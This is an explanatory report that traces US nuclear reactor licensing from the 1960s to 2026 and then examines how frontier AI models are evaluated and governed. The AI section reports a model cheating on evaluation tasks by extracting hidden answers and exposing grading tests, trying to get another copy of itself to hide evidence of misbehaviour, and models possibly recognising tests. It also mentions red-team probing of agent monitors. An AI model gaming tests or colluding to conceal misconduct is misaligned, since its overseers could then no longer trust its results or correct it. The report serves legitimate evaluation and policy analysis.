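Before construction, the company had to show reasonable assurance that its plant would be safe. Under the rule, the burden of proof then moved to the staff, who had to show that any improvement they wanted was worth making. There is a good case for this, because a utility can't plan a plant if reviewers may redesign it whenever they have a new idea. But the rule also gave some legal weight to the money already spent, which Justice Douglas had warned about in the Fermi case.

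The AEC did not define "substantial", just as it had not defined "abundant". Some backfits would have been easy to justify, such as the better emergency cooling that General Electric had promised for Dresden 2. The rule was less helpful for smaller improvements, where people could disagree about both the benefit and the cost.

The ACRS feared that the staff would now hesitate to require changes even when an important safety question was at stake. The trade publication *Nucleonics Week* reported a different worry among companies, which expected the staff to demand more answers before granting a construction permit because changes would be harder to require later. The staff were already asking for more complete information at that stage.

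That would help only with problems reviewers could identify in advance. When the AEC adopted the design criteria a year later, it still had not decided how many backups an emergency cooling system needed or which breaks the system should handle. The AEC could easily apply any later answer to new plants, but to apply it to a plant that already had its permit, the staff would have to show that it added substantial protection.

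## After 1971: what the written criteria changed

The General Design Criteria took effect on 21 May 1971, but the AEC's staff had been using drafts of them since 1966. If written criteria sped up licensing, as the Mitchell Panel had predicted they would, licensing should have started to get faster by the end of the 1960s.

### Licensing times

The panel had wanted to cut the AEC's processing time for construction permit applications to about six months. Instead, the average rose from about a year in 1965 to more than 18 months by 1970, according to Walker and Wellock.

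The workload was probably the main reason. Over those five years the licensing and inspection caseload grew to about seven times its earlier size, while the staff grew by about 50 percent, so each employee had almost five times as much to do. Review times rose by only about half, so each person was probably getting through more work. Written criteria may have helped, but companies were also submitting near copies of earlier designs, and the figures would be the same if the staff had looked less closely.

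Larger plants also raised new questions. The ACRS held up Dresden 3 and Indian Point 2 for about two months in 1966 to ask what a melted core would do. Better criteria probably could not have prevented that delay, because the reviewers had only just thought of the question.

The AEC tried a more direct remedy in December 1968, when it set out the minimum contents of a preliminary safety analysis report. According to the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule proposed in July 2026, the AEC wanted to reduce "time-consuming exchanges" with applicants over missing information. The goal was sensible, but a company that answers the staff's questions in advance may spend as much time before filing as it saves afterwards.

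The AEC had been issuing "provisional" construction permits to companies with incomplete designs, and almost none of these ever became final permits. The distinction had come to mean little, and in March 1970 the AEC also dropped the word "provisional" and kept the same test for every permit.

The effect of the criteria is harder to isolate after 1971. In July of that year, two months after the criteria took effect, a federal appeals court ruled in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland. It held that the National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1970, required the AEC to make its own full assessment of each plant's environmental effects. The staff now had to carry out a second large review alongside the safety review, so comparing licensing times before and after 1971 would partly measure the effect of environmental law.

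Two applications from 1973 make a better comparison, because both companies had to meet the same binding criteria. Georgia Power applied in February to build its Vogtle plant and received a permit in about 16 months. The Seabrook plant in New Hampshire entered the docket in July, and its owners waited three years for a permit. Both companies wanted large Westinghouse pressurised water reactors. But Seabrook had determined opponents, and much of the argument was about what its cooling water would do to marine life. Two plants can't give an average, but they show that reviews under the same design criteria could take very different amounts of time.

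In 1975 the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a Standard Review Plan, which set out, subject by subject, what its staff should examine and what they should accept as meeting the criteria. The plan was a serious attempt to make reviewers treat applicants alike. It also gave each reviewer a long list of things to ask about, so it could have made reviews slower as well as more consistent.

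### Plants older than the rule

A binding rule could make new plants more alike, but dozens of reactors already had permits. Browns Ferry, the Tennessee Valley Authority's three-reactor plant in Alabama, shows how loosely a plant with an earlier permit could be said to meet the criteria.

The three reactors have essentially the same design. When the AEC considered their construction permits, it judged Units 1 and 2 against the 27 draft criteria of 1965 and Unit 3 against the 70 of 1967. An appendix to the plant's safety report, *Conformance to AEC Proposed General Design Criteria*, compares all three with the 70. For each of the nine groups of criteria, the appendix gives the applicant's own interpretation of what the group was intended to require, then concludes that the plant conforms to that interpretation. The AEC could object, but the applicant was the first to interpret the criteria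 and to judge whether the plant met them.

The 1967 criterion on fast shutdown called for two fast systems. Browns Ferry had control rods and a standby liquid system. Its claim of conformity describes the rods as fast enough, but the liquid system only as able to shut down the reactor from full power and keep it shut down as it cools. The claim still counts the group of criteria as met. The ACRS had noticed this weakness in General Electric's designs in March 1967, and claiming conformity did not remove it.

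The writers were more open about brittle fracture. The draft criterion set the same temperature margins for all steel, and they explained that they used smaller margins for thin sections than for thick ones. This was probably good engineering, but it meant a company could depart from one of the few criteria with numbers in it and still claim to follow its intent.

In 1977 the NRC began the Systematic Evaluation Program, a more thorough check of its oldest plants. It examined ten of them in detail, including Oyster Creek, Dresden 2, Connecticut Yankee and the first reactor at San Onofre. The staff drew up a list of 137 safety topics. For each plant, they left out the topics that didn't apply or that they were already handling elsewhere, and compared the plant with then-current requirements on the rest.

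When a plant differed from current requirements, the staff first asked whether it was acceptable for some other reason. They then considered the remaining differences together, with some help from risk estimates, and decided which ones justified new equipment, new procedures or further analysis. They ended with a list of 27 topics on which at least one of the ten plants had needed some correction and other old plants might need it too.

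Some of the corrections were large. The owners of San Onofre kept the first reactor shut from early 1982 until late 1984, mainly to strengthen it against earthquakes. The AEC had approved that reactor in 1964 after a hearing where nobody raised ground displacement. The new review was about shaking, so it doesn't settle the old argument over displacement at Malibu, but it does suggest that the first reviewers had accepted too little protection.

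In 1992, the NRC staff asked the commissioners in SECY-92-223 whether the General Design Criteria formally applied to these plants. The commissioners decided not to apply the criteria to any plant whose construction permit was issued before 21 May 1971. They reasoned that the AEC had reviewed each of these plants individually and found it safe, that the criteria had only written down existing practice, and that applying them now would take a great deal of work for little or no safety benefit. The older plants would not need exemptions.

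Two of these reasons are in tension. If the criteria had only described existing practice, the old plants should have had little trouble meeting them. The commissioners could reasonably answer that proving it would still have been expensive, because engineers would have had to reconstruct the basis for hundreds of decisions made 25 years earlier. But the Systematic Evaluation Program had found real differences, and practice had changed between 1964 and 1971. The decision meant that two similar plants, approved a year apart, could have different legal obligations for as long as they ran.

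### Emergency cooling

Criterion 35, on emergency cooling, still relied on the words "abundant" and "negligible". The AEC's own experiments soon made them hard to use.

In late 1970 and early 1971, engineers in Idaho tested a small model of a pressurised water reactor with an electrically heated core. They drained it as if a pipe had broken, then injected emergency water. Steam pressure held the water back, and most of it ran out through the break without reaching the core. The model was much smaller and simpler than a power plant, so a real reactor might behave differently, but reviewers could no longer assume that emergency water would reach the fuel.

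Someone who reads "abundant" as a quantity might be satisfied by a pump that delivers a great deal of water, but the tests suggested that how hot the fuel would get mattered more. In June 1971, a month after the criteria took effect, the AEC issued interim limits that addressed fuel temperature. A public hearing on the limits began in January 1972 and ran for about 125 days. Critics from the Union of Concerned Scientists cross-examined the AEC's witnesses, and some researchers at AEC-funded laboratories testified that they shared the critics' doubts. The AEC issued a final rule in December 1973.

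| | Criterion 35, February 1971 | Interim limits, June 1971 | Final rule, December 1973 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest cladding temperature | No figure | 2,300°F | 2,200°F |
| Cladding reacted at the worst spot | "Negligible" | No separate figure | 17 percent of its thickness |
| Cladding reacted in the whole core | "Negligible" | 1 percent | 1 percent, measured by the hydrogen released |

The AEC set the temperature limit far below the melting point that the Ergen task force had relied on, to keep the cladding from becoming brittle and shattering when cold water reached it. For cladding 0.024 inches thick, the 17 percent limit allows the equivalent of about 0.004 inches to react.

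The AEC also required companies' calculations to consider breaks of every size up to the complete rupture of the largest pipe, assume the worst single failure in the emergency equipment, and use a decay heat 20 percent above the standard value. For the second Indian Point reactor, that would raise the decay heat just after shutdown from about 193 megawatts to about 232. The staff had removed the word "conservatively" from the criterion in 1971, and less than three years later they had restored the idea as a numerical margin.

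The rule didn't end the disagreement, but a company and a reviewer could now argue about whether a computer program correctly predicted the cladding temperature instead of what "abundant" meant. The first test of such predictions with a nuclear core did not take place until December 1978, at a small reactor in Idaho. In that test and the next, the fuel stayed cooler than the calculations had predicted. In 1988 the NRC allowed companies to use more realistic calculations if they also accounted for the uncertainty.

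A general criterion was still a reasonable place to start. The AEC did not have good enough data in 1967 to defend a limit of 2,200°F, and a number chosen then might have been wrong. But the AEC could have made it clearer that companies and reviewers had no agreed test for whether emergency cooling would work.

### The fire at Browns Ferry

The 1971 criteria already required designers to minimise the chance and effects of fires, and to use noncombustible and heat-resistant materials wherever practical. The Browns Ferry safety report went further, claiming that the plant had noncombustible and fire-resistant materials "throughout". It also described the circuits of the protection systems, which detect trouble and trigger safety equipment, as physically separate, so that no single event could disable them.

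On 22 March 1975, workers at Browns Ferry were using a candle flame to find air leaks where cables passed through a wall. The draught pulled the flame into the polyurethane foam that sealed one opening, and the foam caught fire. The fire spread along the cables on the other side of the wall and burned for about seven hours.

The fire damaged about 1,600 cables, more than 600 of them important to safety. Operators shut down both running reactors, but Unit 1 lost its emergency core cooling systems. The operators lowered the pressure in that reactor and used pumps intended for other jobs to keep the core covered with water. The accident released no harmful amount of radioactivity.

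The plant's layout did not pass the single-failure test, since one fire disabled several backups. To catch the problem on paper, a reviewer would have had to trace each backup system's cables through the building and notice where cables from different systems ran close together. The statement about separate circuits was partly right, since the operators could stop the reactors. But stopping the chain reaction is not enough if the same fire can disable the equipment that removes decay heat.

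The NRC issued detailed fire rules in November 1980, aimed at plants licensed to operate before 1979. Where cables or equipment for two redundant shutdown systems share a fire area outside the containment, the owner generally has to protect them in one of three ways:

- a barrier between them that can withstand fire for three hours
- a horizontal gap of more than 20 feet with nothing combustible in it, together with fire detectors and automatic extinguishing equipment
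- a one-hour barrier around one of them, with the same detectors and extinguishing equipment

An inspector can check the second option with a tape measure. But many older buildings had no room for a 20-foot gap, and the NRC granted hundreds of exemptions. In 2004 it let owners choose a fire standard based partly on risk. Precise rules had made the worst layouts easier to find, but the staff still had to judge many plants individually.

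The NRC made these rules binding on old plants that it later excused from the General Design Criteria. That supports the commissioners' 1992 argument that they could deal with specific hazards in other ways. It also means that the owners of old plants did not have to act on cable separation until a fire had demonstrated the danger.

### From backups to risk estimates

At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, several small faults and human errors combined to cause a partial core melt. The criteria concentrated on equipment and mostly required designers to plan for one failure at a time. *NRC historian details 'safe enough' reactor debate* (Behr, 2021) reports that the accident revived interest in probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely different chains of failures are.

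In *Some Observations On Risk-Informing Appendices A & B*, a 2002 NRC report for the ACRS, J. N. Sorensen considered how this approach might fit the criteria. He found that nine of the 55 criteria called for a system to work despite a single failure, and that 13 dealt with inspection or testing. The criteria used qualitative methods and reflected reactor design in the mid-1960s. One option was to replace some requirements for backups with an overall reliability target. A reviewer would then have to estimate how often a system fails, which the single-failure test doesn't require.

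That would work only if the estimates were good. Long experience can provide failure rates for ordinary pumps, but the data won't include a shared flaw that nobody has noticed. In 2002 the criteria still listed the four unresolved matters from 1971.

### Reactors without water

Sorensen thought slightly more than half of the criteria could apply to reactors not cooled by water, and that the NRC would have to modify or replace the others. Companies proposing such reactors write principal design criteria for their own designs, as applicants did in the 1960s, but they have more guidance to start from. In 2018 the NRC published guidance with three model sets of criteria, one for advanced reactors in general, one for sodium-cooled reactors and one for a type of gas-cooled reactor.

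The sets differ on some basic points. The General Design Criteria require a nearly leaktight containment building. For the gas-cooled reactor, the guidance allows a "functional containment", in which several barriers together hold back radioactivity, starting with coatings on tiny fuel particles. A company can adapt the model criteria, but it has to justify its choices to the staff.

This has revived some of the old arguments. Behr reports that Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists wanted full-scale prototypes of new reactor types before the NRC approved commercial plants, much as Harvey Brooks had wanted one for the Fermi breeder in 1956. Richard Meserve, a former NRC chairman, observed that the business case for many new designs assumed that regulators would relax existing requirements. Christopher Hanson, the chairman in 2021, thought that the rules should use risk estimates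 but that "where data is missing, there must be defense in depth".

A company can now also apply under the NRC's Part 53, a separate set of rules for many types of reactor that took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. Part 53 requires more risk analysis and, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), keeps a limit of 25 rem for the accidents that the plant's design must handle. This is the whole-body figure from 1962, although the modern measure also counts radiation to organs such as the thyroid. The NRC's July proposal would remove outdated material from the older rules' footnote about the 1959 handbook on which the number was based.

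### The rewriting of 2025–2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise all its regulations. Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026) gives the deadline as 23 November 2026. The package the agency proposed in July includes the General Design Criteria. In September, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) listed 26 February 2027 as the date for the final version.

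The proposal would keep the criteria but make it easier to depart from them. At present, a company that wants to depart from a criterion may have to request a formal exemption. Under the new text, it could instead identify and justify the departure in its application. The NRC presents this as a clarification that wouldn't change how its staff review the justification. The 1971 rule partly supports this view, since it already required companies to identify and justify departures. But a departure is easier to miss in a long application than in a formal exemption request.

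The agency also proposes to loosen criterion 28, which in the 1971 numbering covers sudden increases in power. Applicants would no longer have to analyse a control rod dropping out of the core or being forced out by pressure if they could justify analysing a different accident instead. This makes sense for a reactor whose rods can't move that way. For the water-cooled reactors the criterion was written for, the staff would have to make sure the substitute was at least as demanding.

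Companies could also propose alternatives to many other fixed requirements, using risk estimates or measured performance. The NRC would record which alternatives it approved and why. If the reasons are detailed enough, later applicants can see what persuaded the reviewers. Companies in the 1960s often had to guess this from short letters and private meetings.

The package also revisits the Oyster Creek dispute. A preliminary safety report would be detailed enough if it let the agency make the findings needed for a construction permit. The package would also delete wording that could imply a company must have a fully developed loss-of-coolant analysis before it starts building. This is flexible, but a company still can't tell from the rule how much detail will be enough.

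Companies that meet certain conditions could also replace the 1970 quality assurance criteria with a shorter set, under which checks depend on how much each part matters to safety. In some cases the NRC would stop overseeing suppliers. That could save effort on unimportant parts, but the second-hand valves at Oyster Creek came with false certificates, so somebody would still have to check what suppliers delivered.

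The NRC estimates that the July package would save the agency and the industry $1.86 billion in total, before discounting. In the NRC's July announcement (2026), chairman Ho Nieh said that the package "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". McGuire reports that the Nuclear Innovation Alliance said the agency must keep enough guardrails to protect health and the environment.

In November 2026 the NRC also announced a rule that would concentrate ACRS reviews on novel designs and other issues important to safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). This is a sensible way to use a small committee's time, and the Mitchell Panel suggested something similar in 1965. But the ACRS raised its most important question of the 1960s, whether a containment would survive a melted core, partly while reviewing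 Dresden 3, a copy of an earlier plant.

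## 2023–2026: how frontier AI models are reviewed

The United States has no construction permit or operating licence for frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The company that trains a model normally decides whether to release it. Its staff first run evaluations, which are tests or studies of what the model can do or tends to do, and often invite outsiders to run some too.

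An evaluation of capability might check whether a model can break into a computer network. Success shows that it can, but a model that fails might still succeed with better instructions, more attempts or better software tools. An evaluation of tendencies, which researchers call propensities, might check whether a model sabotages work it has been asked to do. In these evaluations, the model might also behave well because it recognises the test.

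### Thresholds written by the companies

Anthropic published the first major safety framework for frontier models in September 2023, and OpenAI published a draft that December. In these frameworks, a company names capabilities that could cause severe harm and sets a threshold for each. It promises to test its models for these capabilities and to add safeguards if a model crosses a threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the frameworks in December 2025 and listed the elements they share. But each company writes its own thresholds and can revise them.

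Some thresholds are fairly concrete. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement if it can work as a superhuman research scientist, or if it speeds up research so much that a generation of progress takes a fifth as long as in 2024, for several months in a row. The second test includes a number, but somebody has to decide what counts as a generation, and the company could confirm the result only after the acceleration had happened.

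OpenAI's framework gives an internal safety group the job of advising on releases. The company's leadership makes the final decision.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and published its findings on 26 June. OpenAI gave METR access to the final model and to a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual guardrails. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working on a problem. OpenAI answered a questionnaire about risk and supplied a guide to setting up its coding software. METR did not say how long it had for the tests.

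It tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of software task that the model can complete half the time. Length here means how long the task would take a skilled person. Testers give the model tasks of many lengths and fit a curve to the results:

P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

P is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half.

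GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tasks more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it added code to its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests used to grade its work. METR had to decide how to score these attempts.

An invented example shows why the choice matters. Suppose a model tries many eight-hour tasks, solves 40 percent honestly, cheats on 35 percent and fails the rest. The middle column of the table gives the horizons calculated from these tasks alone, with b set to 1 to keep the arithmetic simple. The last column gives METR's estimates for the real model.

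| Treatment of cheating | Invented example (hours) | GPT-5.6 Sol (hours) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Count it as failure | 5.3 | 11.3 (95% interval: 5 to 40) |
| Discard those attempts | 12.8 | 71 (95% interval: 13 to 11,400) |
| Count it as success | 24 | More than 270 |

The highest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is about 24 times the lowest, though all the estimates are based on the same attempts by the same model. The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is about five and a half years of full-time work. It is so high partly because METR discarded the attempts in which the model cheated, which left no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

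METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which is reasonable because the model did not do the task. But the method may understate a model's ability, since a model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It added that the prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator could have got different results even with the same scoring method.

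METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement and would not enable fully automated AI research. That conclusion may well have been right, but METR's own main test had not given a usable answer, so the outside evaluator relied largely on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, along with the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

METR concentrated on capability because it thought capability was the more important limit on catastrophic risk from current models. It saw some worrying behaviour, and OpenAI told it about more, including attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was reassured that OpenAI had noticed and shared these incidents. It argued that a company able to catch fairly open misconduct would probably catch something worse, such as systematic attempts to gain power.

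That reassurance does not automatically carry over to later models, as METR acknowledged. If a future model misbehaves less, its developers may have fixed the fault, or the model may have learned to hide it. METR thought evaluators would need deep access to a company's internal systems to tell these apart, and a traditional test before release does not provide that access.

OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. METR understood this review to be a check for confidential information and changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

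### What outside evaluators can see and publish

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists several purposes for outside assessments, including checking the company's safety claims and guarding against blind spots. An evaluator can check a claim by reading the company's evidence, but finding a blind spot usually requires looking for evidence the company doesn't have.

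METR reviewed two of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of the company's report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work, and found the evidence generally clear. In May, METR (2026) published a review of a February report on the risk of catastrophe if Anthropic's models automated AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. For the May review, METR saw five passages missing from the public version and a draft of an internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

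A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its own AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision). The tester found several new vulnerabilities that someone who only read Anthropic's account of those systems would probably have missed.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a broader pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Between 16 February and 16 March, METR assessed the risks from AI agents working inside the four companies. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. This filled a gap left by pre-release testing, since a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it. METR wrote private reports for the companies and needed their approval to disclose any non-public information.

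Anthropic then gave METR greater access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), the company announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

METR soon used this access to disagree with the company. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's help with the research probably explained most of the increase. In a separate review, it found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

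This is good evidence that access can change a finding, and that the right to publish matters too. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That reason is plausible, but the redaction means that other researchers can't repeat the analysis and have to trust METR's judgment on the central question.

OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. Four assessors might notice more than one would, but if their scopes don't overlap, nobody will learn whether they would have agreed about the same risk.

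### Government testing in the United States

The US government's testing centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. In August 2024 the centre announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and MeriTalk reports that it later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026.

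By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased models. Companies often gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed. This helps testers measure what a model can do, but they need the ordinary version to test how well the safeguards work. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

In September the president ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", after which the centre changed its name. The Department of Commerce is making the same change in its own communications. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes a centre that makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. The centre is also supposed to represent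 the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, so the same small office tests the industry's products and defends its interests.

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a November Associated Press report on ABC News, said the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. Critics feared that political staff might alter or bury the centre's findings, while others thought that being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money.

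A separate process covers models with advanced hacking abilities. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, set it out:

1. Agencies develop a classified set of tests and a threshold for cyber capability.
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on crosses the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials.
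3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together.

Every step is voluntary for the developer, and the order rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence. Testers get at most thirty days. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the process could miss risks if large developers decline to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow or the review is too short. It also mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The government could therefore order a company to suspend access to a model that the company needed no permission to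 release.

The administration finished the details of its voluntary AI safety tests by 3 August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the official who announced the tests were final did not immediately explain what they would measure or how the government would report the results. The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

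It makes sense to keep some cyber tests secret, because developers could train a model to do well or badly on published questions, and some questions might help attackers. But in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. She also notes that there are no public criteria for trusted partners. She proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. They already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. They could check classified tests without publishing them, but this would take extra time, and the government may have only 30 days.

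Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX also signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that they agreed on dates in December. Each company is to hire an outside auditor and form an internal safety team by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

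If the companies keep to these dates, the auditors will arrive at least a month before the standards are due. They could use that time to point out gaps in the drafts, but an auditor who helps write a company's standards is in a poor position to judge later whether they were strict enough.

### The UK institute's published method

In 2023 the British government set up what is now the AI Security Institute as a research body, not a regulator. The institute has published more detail about some of its methods than the US government has about its classified tests.

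*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined whether four models, including Claude Opus 4.1, would sabotage safety research in simulated scenarios where each acted as a research assistant inside a frontier AI company. It also examined whether the models could distinguish a test from real use, and how inclined they were to do so.

A model's good behaviour in a test is fairly strong evidence of how it would behave in real use if the model can't distinguish the two, and much weaker evidence if it can. Publishing the method lets other researchers debate whether the test scenarios are realistic enough, which they can't do with a classified benchmark.

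### What the laws leave open

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier developers, and the European Union has a code of practice for general-purpose AI. These contain more written rules than the federal arrangements do, but the rules mostly cover what companies must disclose and when.

| Law or code | Written down | Left to judgment |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks; incident reports within 15 days; protection for whistleblowers | Where to set capability thresholds and which safeguards are enough |
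| New York's RAISE Act, in effect from 1 January 2027 | Published safety frameworks; incident reports within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation | How strict a company's framework should be |
| Illinois's SB 315, in effect from the start of 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028 | How much evidence should satisfy an auditor |
| EU code of practice, published in July 2025 | Risks that signatories must assess; reports on each model; outside evaluation in many cases | How much risk is acceptable |

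SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. A large developer must describe how it decides whether a model could contribute to such an incident. But the law does not set a maximum acceptable probability for one, so two companies could publish honest frameworks and accept very different levels of risk.

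The RAISE Act applies to large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The act requires them to report incidents within three days, while California usually allows fifteen. The shorter deadline could get information to officials sooner, but companies will often know less about an incident's cause when they report it.

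Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of these developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised and kept proper records. Checking whether those were the right tests is harder, and a company could fully comply with a weak framework.

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. In its safety chapter, signatories agree to assess four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over a model. They define levels of risk for their own models and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. They must also use outside evaluators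 unless an exception applies, for example if they can't find qualified ones.

### Standards for measurement

Published standards offer limited help with these judgments. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) gives organisations a voluntary process for identifying, measuring and managing risks, but it leaves them to decide how much risk to tolerate. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems, and an auditor can certify that a company meets them without measuring how dangerous its latest model is.

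Government institutes from several countries formed an international network in November 2024 and have run joint tests to compare their methods. The joint tests are useful because institutes can ask a model the same questions and get different results if they give it different instructions, tools or numbers of attempts. Comparing their results therefore requires a record of those choices as well as the score.

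For GPT-5.6 Sol, a standard would also have had to specify how to score cheating. METR showed its uncertainty by publishing all three estimates of the model's time horizon, the first about 11 hours and the last more than 270. An evaluator could have published either of those figures alone without making an arithmetic error.

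## Arguments for and against applying the reactor experience to AI

People proposed licensing frontier models before most of the current arrangements existed. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) lists the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic among those who had publicly supported "approval regulation", under which a company can't release a product until a regulator approves it.

In Salvador's scheme, a developer would need permission to train any model that used more than a set amount of computing power. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for releasing that particular model, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model met each one. Salvador took the idea from aircraft certification, but the list resembles the principal design criteria that companies wrote for their own reactors. Salvador names five main obstacles, including writing a complete list and finding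 reliable experiments.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) borrows directly from nuclear power. Before a large training run, a developer might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, as companies do to build and operate nuclear plants. Regulators might later have to approve the run and then the release, at roughly the points where a reactor needs a construction permit and an operating licence.

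*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with broad principles, such as keeping risk to an acceptable level, and making most of them more specific as good practice emerges. In the meantime, regulators would watch developers closely, perhaps from inside the developers' offices. The paper cites American nuclear regulation as an example of detailed rules that became more flexible. But the early years of nuclear regulation fit the paper's own recommendation better, since the AEC began with general criteria and regulators later added numerical requirements for emergency cooling and fire protection.

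Newer writers disagree about whether to use nuclear precedents. Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, thinks AI companies could learn a lot from the nuclear industry. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. But the Manhattan Project built weapons, and an analogy with power stations could still be useful even if the one with weapons is poor.

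*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz describes the works on domestic safety regulation as relatively new and quite optimistic. She argues that a precedent can be useful even when two technologies differ, because it can show what won't work. But historical cases have no controlled comparison, so nobody can find out how reactor licensing would have gone if the AEC had written its criteria in 1956.

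### How AI models differ from reactors

A reviewer could calculate a reactor's decay heat from its power, and each fission product decays at the same rate in every plant. There is no similar calculation for AI. Judge, Nitzberg and Russell (2025) point out in *When code isn’t law* that regulators can't directly analyse modern AI systems or audit them against regulations, because the systems' behaviour emerges from training rather than deliberate design. Belfield says governments use computing power as a stand-in for danger because people often learn what a model can do only after training it.

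*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) describes this as having "no common measuring stick". It proposes that, within six months, American agencies publish hazard levels for AI partly modelled on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities. Six months may be long enough to write the levels, but nobody can yet measure a model's potential for harm the way engineers can measure how much radioactive material a building holds.

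This difference can be overstated. Reviewers knew a good deal of reactor physics and still assumed for years that a containment would survive a melted core. AI testers can also copy a model exactly and attack it thousands of times without damaging anything, whereas the AEC could not break the largest pipe in a working power reactor to see what happened.

They lose much of that advantage if the model, unlike a pump, can recognise a test, and repeating the same test would not fix this.

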